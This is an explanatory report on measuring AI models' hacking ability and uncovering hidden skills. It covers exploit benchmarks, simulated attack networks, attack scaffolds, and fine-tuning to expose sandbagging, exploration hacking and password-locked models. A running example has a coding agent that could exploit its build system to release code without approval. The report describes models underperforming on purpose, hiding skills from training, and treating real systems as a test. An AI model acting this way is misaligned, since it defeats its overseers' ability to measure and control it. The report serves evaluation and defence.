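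Readers can't get an upper bound or even a success rate from a list of successes unless evaluators also report the failed attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, two successes on two randomly chosen targets would suggest a success rate of at least 22 per cent, while two successes on 200 would suggest a rate of no more than about 3 per cent. OpenAI describes several evaluations of this kind but gives results for only two targets, so readers can't make either calculation.

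Spending also matters, because more searching usually finds more flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May, after some of them gained access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in computing credits to the project, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

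The number of flaws an agent finds also depends on how many remain after earlier searches. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other tools may already have found nearly all of curl's flaws, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is bad at finding them.

Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 1,748 programs from 431 projects without telling the models where to look. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22, about one for every 80 programs. An evaluator can use these figures to predict what a similar search would find. They don't set an upper bound on GPT-5's ability, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed or how many more it would have found with a larger budget.

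Lee and Brumley's figures also give a rough cost for exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview's 123 attempts without extra prompts cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 in total. It exploited 18 flaws, so the cost was about $1,400 per exploited flaw. An attacker with a valuable target could afford this, and so could a company testing its own defences.

### From the laboratory to the build system

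The coding agent in the running example already has the company's source code, a place to run programs and months of access, so its conditions are closer to a researcher's than an outside intruder's. Results from tests that provide these things are more relevant to it than to an attacker who has only a web address. These results apply mainly to one route to an unapproved release, which is exploiting a flaw in the build system.

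Astra's success on the operating system is especially relevant if the agent runs in an ordinary user's account on a build machine, because an agent with full control of the machine could reach other data and credentials stored there. If the company is months behind on security updates, a publicly known flaw could be enough, and the agent could use the fix to work out where the flaw is.

Missing source code for some parts of the build system may not be much of an obstacle. OpenAI tested models on reverse-engineering 262 compiled programs without their source code, all derived from 19 programs written privately to prevent contamination. With four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and Sol 68.7 per cent.

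The budget is a bigger difference. An agent fixing a routine bug would not normally have 64 subagents and 29 hours, and the company would probably notice the cost. Exploiting a known flaw takes a much smaller budget. When Mythos Preview ran its own code on an ExploitBench flaw, it usually did so between turns 110 and 200, and an agent that works for hundreds of steps on one task has enough turns to do the same. The company can compare its own limits on turns and tokens with those in the tests, but it should also allow for progress that the agent saves from one bug fix to the next.

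Like agents in most capture-the-flag tasks, the research agents were given a target and did not have to avoid detection. Lee and Brumley explicitly leave out evading security software, keeping access after the break-in, and making an exploit reliable on systems that differ from the test system. Because of these omissions, the results overstate how well an agent would do against a well-monitored company. But a small company's build system may be much easier to attack than a browser that experts have spent years hardening.

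Safety filters may prevent a deployed model from using this ability, but the evidence is narrow. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task, and the filters stopped it before its first action in 88 per cent of cases. In those tasks, GPT-5.5 received an open request for an exploit. The company's agent would receive an ordinary request to fix a bug, so a filter would have to detect the attack from the agent's own actions.

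## What do simulated networks show that separate tasks miss?

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. The agent usually starts with access to one machine and a goal, such as administrator control of the whole network, and has to find its own way from computer to computer. Most capture-the-flag tasks end when the agent breaks into one system, but on a range it may then have another problem to solve.

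*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on a simulated network that imitates the 2017 attack on the credit bureau Equifax. The agent first took over a web server that led nowhere, and it had to recognise this and go back. On another server it found login details for the company's databases, and it then had to keep track of 48 databases while copying data out of each. Its success depended on planning, memory and recovery from a wrong turn, none of which a test of a single step would have measured.

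### Progress through The Last Ones

AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate intrusion mentioned earlier, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run in the study completed 22 steps.

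That run completed 69 per cent of the steps, but AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 per cent. The ten remaining steps would take about three times as long each, so counting steps makes the agent look closer to finishing than it was. The hours are rough, and AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

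Cooling Tower was much harder for these models. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps and never completed more than three.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 per cent. AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps (a log-linear relation), with no plateau. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps at the larger budget, about six more than at the smaller one. If this relation held, Opus 4.6 would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps, although a lucky run might finish with far fewer.

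Token budgets matter on shorter tasks too. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. Raising the budget takes money but no technical skill, so an evaluator who stops early may underestimate what even an unskilled attacker could do.

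Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. With 100 million tokens per attempt, it finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. If every step had been equally hard and the model had only one try at each, then by the product rule the unfinished attempts would have averaged about 12 steps. The later steps were therefore probably harder for the model, as they would be for people.

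AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. This is weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

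The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower shows how a range can mislead. The model got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. An evaluator who read only the final result might have concluded that it couldn't.

### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones, like a capture-the-flag task, has planted weaknesses that help the agent. AISI built Zero Energy to remove that advantage. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find and use an attack path in a company network that has no intentional way in and whose design security experts have reviewed.

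Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its defences, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that protects individual machines, and a separate workstation for the most powerful accounts. The network's corporate, management and research systems are administered separately. The models started on a machine with network access but no login for any of these systems. Their goal was administrator control of the research systems, and AISI told them nothing about how to get it.

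Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to estimate its time horizon, which would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's median run after about 3 per cent of the tokens it needed.

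Sol had done almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's separate network tasks, so an evaluator with only those scores would have expected little difference between them on Zero Energy. AISI also saw a kind of behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced. The models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

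Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with the same design. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

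AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore do not prove that the models could have got past those machines. But the mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because Sol presumably faced the same network and still failed. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and the range is supposed to measure, in part, whether models can notice and use such errors.

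### The model or the scaffold?

Singer and colleagues tested whether an agent's failures on a simulated network come from the model or from its scaffold. They built 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines and gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each. An attempt succeeded if the agent obtained at least one of the network's critical files or machines.

With a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, Sonnet 4 succeeded at least once in only 3 of the 40 networks. Singer and colleagues then added Incalmo, a layer that lets the model choose among five general tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, while ordinary programs work out and run the commands. Incalmo also stores what the agent has discovered and calculates possible routes through the network, so the model doesn't have to keep everything in the text it is working from. With this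 layer, the same model succeeded in 37 networks, including 28 where it succeeded on all five attempts. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model usage.

Judging by the logs, the unaided runs seem to have gone wrong in several ways. In the networks that Singer and colleagues analysed, 47 to 90 per cent of what the models did, depending on the model, was irrelevant to the attack. The models also carried out 6 to 41 per cent of tasks incorrectly, and one such error could block everything that depended on it. Long outputs accumulated too. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names, which probably made it harder for the model to keep track of its plan.

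Singer and colleagues used ten of the networks to test which parts of Incalmo mattered. When they replaced the five general tasks with 19 ready-made smaller actions, including working exploits, none of the ten models tested succeeded in any network. The models did not have to write the exploits themselves, which suggests that they had trouble choosing and combining the smaller actions. When Singer and colleagues kept the general tasks but removed the models' access to the stored information and calculated routes, the models still succeeded in some networks, though in one to five fewer than with the full system.

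With the full layer, each of the ten models succeeded in 6 to 9 of the ten networks, including small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. Incalmo did part of the planning by calculating the routes, so these results don't show that the models could plan an attack unaided. A stricter test would replace the model with a simple rule-based program and count how many networks it succeeded in. Singer and colleagues did test Caldera, an attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it was largely ineffective. That suggests the models contributed something, but Caldera also lacks Incalmo's layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the models' contribution.

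The score of 37 may also overstate how well Incalmo would work elsewhere. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the project, said that the team built some of an earlier version's tools with the test networks in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. Success also required obtaining just one critical asset. Over five attempts, the agent obtained every critical asset in only 9 of the 40 networks.

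Newer models need less of this help. On the Equifax range, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave up before finding its targets when it worked without Incalmo, but with Incalmo it copied data from all 48 databases. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a command line and standard security tools, and it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. But without the specialised layer, it made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 ranges in that test. In Zero Energy, the Astra models wrote some of their own tools.

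A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests that the scaffold can outweigh large differences between models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm had each model attack a defended network one command at a time, without supporting software. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Booz Allen then gave the model it had ranked 15th an attack harness, which is a scaffold built for intrusions, and that model matched the leader. The original ranking indicates what the models can do alone, but it would badly mislead a company worried about attackers who can add a harness.

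Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that criminals are combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap models that anyone can download (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). To estimate the threat from people, evaluators should therefore test a model with the best attack scaffold they can find. For the coding agent, they need to ask what scaffold it could assemble from inside the build system. It can already write and run code, so if it could also download a public framework or write a simple one, a test with only its everyday scaffold would understate its ability.

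### From a range to a real company

Testing an agent on a simulated network requires less extrapolation than scoring its skills separately, because the agent has to complete the whole attack. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which implies, at 95 per cent confidence, that its success rate on that network is at least 78 per cent. But this bound doesn't apply to other companies' networks, because Zero Energy isn't a random sample of them. It is small, has no real users or old, forgotten systems, and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations also rely on cloud services.

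The lack of active defenders is the main reason to suspect that ranges overstate what would work elsewhere. On The Last Ones, agents are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and AISI says it cannot tell from the results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. GPT-6 Astra solved only about half of Irregular's separate evasion tasks, a weakness that its results on the Zero Energy range don't show. In its median run there, a security team would have had almost two days to notice it, so some of its 11 successes might well have failed against a team that responded.

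Real defenders vary widely, though. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had human experts attack two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The experts gained network-wide control in both, and only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). A range without defenders may be a fairly good model of the organisation that didn't.

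Ranges can also understate an agent's ability. AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

Ranges are slow to build, and a new model can make one obsolete at once. In spring 2026 AISI had only two, too few to use for its time-horizon estimate, and Mythos Preview soon completed both. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The first models to solve it did so in every completed run, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Zero Energy can still distinguish Sol from Astra, but the only improvements over Astra it can measure in the next model are in speed and cost.

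A simulated network protects outsiders only while it is isolated from the internet. Anthropic describes three incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with a partner had left internet access on, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Designers add realistic details to make a test more accurate, but those details also make it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test.

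The software company could build a small simulated network from a copy of its own build system, with dummy credentials and a few machines standing in for its customers'. The agent would start with its usual permissions, keep its notes between attempts and have as large a budget as it might accumulate over months of work. The engineers would monitor alerts as they normally do. The company would have to tell the agent to release code without approval, so that the test measured its ability rather than its restraint.

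The copy of the build system should keep the original's untidy leftovers, such as forgotten access tokens. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the cases in summer 2026 where models reached real systems during tests, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. An engineer who tidies up while making the copy might remove a token like the one the PocketOS agent found, and so remove the tested agent's easiest way in.

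## Can training uncover an ability that a model does not show?

A model that fails a test may still have the ability. Refusals, weak scaffolds and sandbagging can cause the failure, but so can a poor prompt or an unfamiliar answer format. Some causes are hard to guess. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Better prompts and scaffolds remove many of these obstacles, as the capture-the-flag scores showed, but evaluators can't know that they have found the best prompt. They can instead train the model on the task.

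Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrow set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators provide demonstrations (examples of the task done well), and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or person scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning is useful when evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

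### Why a short round of training should be enough

The argument for supervised fine-tuning runs as follows:

1. If the model already has the skill, a refusal, a misunderstanding or a decision to underperform is what stops it from giving a good answer.
2. Training penalises every answer that differs from the demonstration, whatever the reason for the difference.
3. Removing an obstacle takes a small change to the model, while building a new skill takes a large one, so a few examples should be enough to remove the obstacle.
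4. If the model still does badly after training on good demonstrations, it probably lacks the skill.

Redwood Research applies this to sandbagging. A sandbagging model has to reason that it is being tested and should do badly, and training can reduce its errors by removing that reasoning. Models learn "do not refuse" from very few examples, and "do not sandbag" is a similarly simple rule.

The argument assumes that the model can't resist the training. In theory, a model could reason in a way that keeps training from changing its goals or its sandbagging, which researchers call gradient hacking. To do this, it would have to predict how changes to its parameters would affect its behaviour, which Redwood Research thinks would probably require very advanced abilities.

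Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures. Demonstrations are expensive, so evaluators may have too few, and human demonstrations may not suit the model. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people could make them perform worse.

A model might also sandbag only on the task that matters most. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on just one of the ten, there is a 50 per cent chance that training never penalises it. Models can also sometimes recognise text they didn't write, so a model might imitate the demonstrations during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

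### Models with a known hidden skill

To test whether training can uncover a hidden skill, researchers need models whose hidden skill they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by password-locking them, which meant training each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. Most of their models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

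On the tasks with long answers, training many times on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The model's explanations of errors in code improved quickly but never became as good as those it gave with the password.

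The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues found that locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations surpassed that model but often stayed far below their own hidden level, regardless of the number of examples. The researchers point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to draw out hacking skills. A low score is less reassuring after training on a weaker model's demonstrations than after training on expert work.

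Training on one hidden skill often unlocked others. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked all the rest, and when a model's coding and mathematics skills were both hidden, training on either helped unlock the other. This usually worked even when each skill had its own password, though results for multiple-choice questions varied by subject. But training on a skill that had never been hidden was not very effective. If only a model's hacking skills were hidden, training it on ordinary programming might therefore not unlock them.

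Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden skill at coding and at explaining errors, but it did much worse on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model imitated hardly ever solved a problem. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts has only about a 6 per cent chance of containing a success to learn from.

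*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to elicit hidden abilities from password-locked models, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

Artificial locks may be easier to remove than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to bring out. They also locked some very small models from the start of training rather than afterwards. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many.

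### Was the ability revealed or taught?

An evaluator usually has no password and has to interpret a rise in score without knowing what the model was hiding. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and another team tried to work out which ones sandbagged. The second team classified only one model correctly without training the models, and two when it trained them.

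Yet the training fully recovered the abilities that both sandbagging models were hiding. The researchers trained each model on a single correct demonstration of the task, written by a stronger model, and kept the version with the largest gain. The training also raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the team still suspected it of sandbagging. Another, which the team knew to be honest, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

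The clearest example is Oak, a sandbagging model that underperformed on InterCode-CTF, the high school hacking exercises, often by making faulty tool calls. The password raised its score by 13 points, which is how much Oak had deliberately hidden. Training on one demonstration, which the researchers did only after the game, raised the original score by about 36 points. The demonstration may have taught Oak something new that accounts for the other 23 points, or it may have brought out an ability that Oak didn't show even with the password. An evaluator who saw only the 36-point rise could have concluded that Oak was deliberately hiding almost three times as much as it was.

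Whether training taught the skill or revealed it doesn't matter much if the concern is an attacker who can fine-tune the model, because the attacker could use either. It matters a great deal for the coding agent, which the company has no plans to train to make unapproved releases. A taught skill would make the deployed agent look more capable than it is, while a skill it already had could appear in deployment whenever the agent had a reason to use it.

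Evaluators can look at how much training the improvement needed. *Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent.

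Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a way to measure the information a model absorbs. The "loss" on an example is the model's surprise at the correct answer, which they express in bits. For *n* training examples, the excess description length is

(sum of the losses on each example, just before training on it) − *n* × (the final model's average loss on new examples)

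Suppose two models start with a loss of 5 bits per example and finish with 1 bit after 1,000 examples. One drops to 1 bit after the first example, so it absorbed 5 − 1 = 4 bits. The other improves steadily, with an average loss 2 bits above its final level, so it absorbed about 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 bits. The two models could have identical scores before and after training, but the first probably had the skill already.

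Fast learning doesn't prove that a model had a hidden skill, though. Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration of noughts and crosses raised most of the models, including honest ones, to nearly perfect scores. The opponent always played the same moves, so the models could win by copying the game they had seen. Donoway and colleagues add that an early jump in scores may come from learning the answer format. Evaluators therefore need test tasks that require the same skill as the demonstration but have different solutions.

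Evaluators can also compare a suspect model with one known to be honest. If the same training raises the honest model's score by 10 points and the suspect model's by 36, perhaps 10 of those 36 points have nothing to do with sandbagging. But honest models' gains varied between models and tasks, so evaluators need several comparisons.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, update only a small share of a model's trainable parameters, so that it has little room to learn anything new, and compare the result with that of unrestricted training. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, occasionally claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When they trained it to do this openly and updated 5 per cent of those parameters, the behaviour reached 64 per cent of the level that unrestricted training produced. The figure was zero for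 angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

The method works only within a range of parameter counts, because the model learns nothing with too few and everything with too many. It has also been used to test behaviours that models can already produce, not skills they may lack, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives a wrong answer. It is a promising check on a hacking score, but not yet a sound basis for a release decision.

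*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding random noise to models' parameters could raise the scores of those that were sandbagging. Noise contains no information about the task, so it can't have taught them the answers. But when Taylor and colleagues tried a similar technique after their game, they judged that it would have taken great effort and would still have raised suspicion of honest models.

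### Training a model to hack

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss directly on hacking before releasing it for anyone to download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

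The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high school and college level. The model had a command line with security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final tests.

The training had little effect. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than OpenAI's o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and scaffolds that chose the best of several actions, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75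 per cent of them. That many tries might be practical against a private copy of a program, but hardly against a live system.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level of cyber capability, so it inferred that a trained gpt-oss did too. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reached this conclusion after reviewing the tests, and the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

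The small gain suggests that gpt-oss had little hidden hacking skill. It had never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. On one biology test, by contrast, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and similar training raised its score above that of human experts.

But the training may also have been unsuited to the problem. Most of the model's failures were general, such as mismanaging time limits and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and 264 hacking puzzles may not be enough to correct them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was fairly small and contained no real zero-day flaws, and that their scaffold was basic. The basic scaffold is a serious limitation, because a score of zero on simulated networks is weak evidence of what attackers could do with a specialised layer like Incalmo.

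The result is therefore better evidence of what people could do with gpt-oss in August 2025 than of what they could do with it later. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and scaffolds and training methods keep improving. Redwood Research doubts that any developer's test team can stand in for the whole research community over time.

If direct training works, it also produces a model that is better at causing harm. OpenAI did not release its trained versions, but it still had to build and store them. Training on harmless tasks avoids this problem, provided that the skill carries over to hacking.

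### Models that withhold good attempts

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, a weakness that supervised fine-tuning does not share. A common version compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the scores. A model could exploit this by deliberately never making a good attempt, which Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking.

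Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to hide skills, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover them. The results differed greatly depending on how the skills were hidden. On four-option biology questions, one version aimed for wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 25 per cent, the level of guessing, to more than 50 per cent. Another always tried to choose the shortest option, and its accuracy stayed flat. It followed its rule only about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the first version. To an evaluator, the version with flat accuracy would have looked like a model that can't learn the subject.

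In a second experiment, the model wrote faulty code only when a task mentioned Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software. It passed about 65 per cent of the checks on ordinary tasks and about 20 per cent on those that mentioned Inspect. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the hidden skill after a short round of locking, but very little after a longer one. Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored the skill in both cases within about 100 steps. The evaluators could use demonstrations from a less capable model, as long as they could select its best solutions.

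The researchers had trained these models to resist, so the results show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. Jang and colleagues also found that current leading models can reason about holding back in this way when they have enough information about their training. The models seemed to be limited more by their readiness to act on such a plan than by their ability to devise one.

Combining training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning may help where evaluators lack expert demonstrations. Even mediocre demonstrations can make good attempts more common, so that reinforcement learning has some to reward. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that the combination reliably drew out hidden skill in mathematics, science and competitive programming, even though the supervisors couldn't fully check the answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may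 have found a way to stop AI models* notes that the tests used short, single-step tasks, and that the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment.

Both limits matter for the coding agent, whose work has many steps and a recognisable setting. If the company can fine-tune a copy of the model, its engineers could demonstrate one unapproved release in a mock build system. They would then test the copy in a second mock system, with the credential in a different place and a different release process, so that it can't succeed by repeating what it saw. If the copy succeeds after one demonstration, and an older model trained the same way needs hundreds, the deployed agent could probably make such a release already. If the copy still fails, the engineers should try more and better demonstrations before concluding that the agent can't make such a release. They should also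 check that the mock systems look enough like the real one for the model to treat them alike.

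## Does skill on a harmless analogue carry over to the real task?

To avoid training a better hacker, evaluators can train the model on a harmless analogue. A good analogue has the same structure as the harmful task. The agent must find similar information, the steps depend on one another in the same way, the system gives similar feedback, and the agent has similar chances to go wrong.

For the coding agent, the harmful task is to release code that no engineer has approved. An analogue could be a mock museum archive on an isolated machine. The agent has a reader's account and must post a notice on the archive's public page, which only publishers can change. Curators can open more files than readers, and someone accidentally left a publisher's key in an old maintenance file. The rules allow the agent to use any key it finds. It has to spot the key, work out from the permissions list what the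 key opens, put the notice into the required format and publish it.

| Feature | Unapproved release | Museum archive |
|---|---|---|
| Information to find | Where the credential is and what it permits | Where the key is and what it opens |
| Dependencies | Code must build before release | Notice must pass a format check before posting |
| Feedback | Error messages from the build system | Error messages from the archive |
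| Chances of error | Wrong version, failed build | Wrong account, rejected notice |
| Secrecy | Engineers may notice | Nobody to hide from |
| Consequences | Customers install the code | Evaluators reset the archive |
| Model's attitude | Policy forbids the act | The rules allow it |

The last three rows don't match. Evaluators can imitate some of the consequences by allowing only one attempt to post the notice. Secrecy is harder to imitate. Ending the attempt after 50 commands would reward the agent for using fewer commands, but it wouldn't test whether the agent can judge what an engineer would notice.

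The analogue deliberately permits the search, so a model that would refuse to misuse a credential has no reason to refuse, and its failures are more likely to reflect its ability. Refusals can make the results of a sensitive test very hard to interpret. On one OpenAI test of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if its refusals count as correct, so whether it reached the 80 per cent pass mark depends on how refusals are counted. But telling a model that it may use any key also hints that there is a key to find. Evaluators can weaken the hint by placing that rule in a long list of ordinary archive rules.

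A harmful task is easier to match with a harmless one when only its content is harmful. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes WebDojo, a set of mock websites with 70 harmful tasks and 70 harmless ones with similar instructions, such as buying illegal goods and buying legal ones. The agent can follow much the same steps in both cases. An unapproved release is harder to match because getting round the approval is part of the task, and an approved release doesn't include that step.

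Someone also has to check that the analogues are harmless. For *Membrane* (2026), a paper on defending agents, three people independently rated 100 harmless counterparts of harmful requests. In no case did a majority judge the counterpart harmful, and on average they looked innocent, at 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, but one rater thought that two of the cybercrime counterparts could have harmful uses. The museum archive would probably draw the same objection, since finding a stray key is also useful to intruders.

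### From puzzle scores to an estimate

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Build many archives and set some aside. The held-out ones should differ in structure, with other permission layers and other places for the key, because new file names alone would test very little.
2. Train a copy of the model on the remaining archives and measure its success on the held-out ones.
3. Test both the original model and the trained copy on a contained realistic task, such as an unapproved release in a mock build system. Engineers first complete the task themselves to confirm that it is possible, and a program checks whether the code reached the mock customers' machines.
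4. Repeat this with several models, and use the gaps between puzzle scores and realistic scores to correct the estimate for the next model.

The puzzles are still useful when a realistic test exists, because the realistic test takes a lot of resources to build and keep sealed, and a model may refuse it or underperform on purpose. If the puzzles predict its results well, evaluators can use them for each new model and run the realistic test only occasionally. They could also check the procedure on a model whose hidden skill they already know, such as a password-locked model.

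Suppose four older models solve 30, 50, 70 and 80 per cent of the held-out archives, and succeed at the mock release 15, 35, 50 and 65 per cent of the time. The archive scores overestimate success at the mock release by 15 to 20 points. If a new model solves 90 per cent of the archives, a reasonable first estimate for the mock release is about 74 per cent.

The gap between performance on the analogue and on the real task may differ from model to model. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 separate hacking challenges at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier solved all 22. But on long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. If the 22 challenges were the same in both reports, a correction based on Sol would have badly underestimated Astra's success rate on the long scenarios.

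The training can also fail if the puzzles are too hard. A model with a 5 per cent chance per attempt fails all eight attempts at a puzzle about 66 per cent of the time. If only complete solutions earn a reward, reinforcement learning then has no successful attempt to reinforce. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) avoided this by rewarding the share of requirements that each attempt met, in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Evaluators could similarly give partial credit for finding the key or identifying what it opens.

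Puzzles may also contain accidental clues. OpenAI retired a test on protein binding partly because some versions of its model had inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a setting. It retired a DNA design test because the "correct" answers came from another predictive model, so a high score could have meant the tested model was copying the predictor's mistakes. An independent check on the realistic task is therefore essential.

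If training on archives teaches a skill that carries over, the trained copy will also be better at the real task. Evaluators therefore have to protect that copy as carefully as one trained on hacking, even though the puzzles are harmless.

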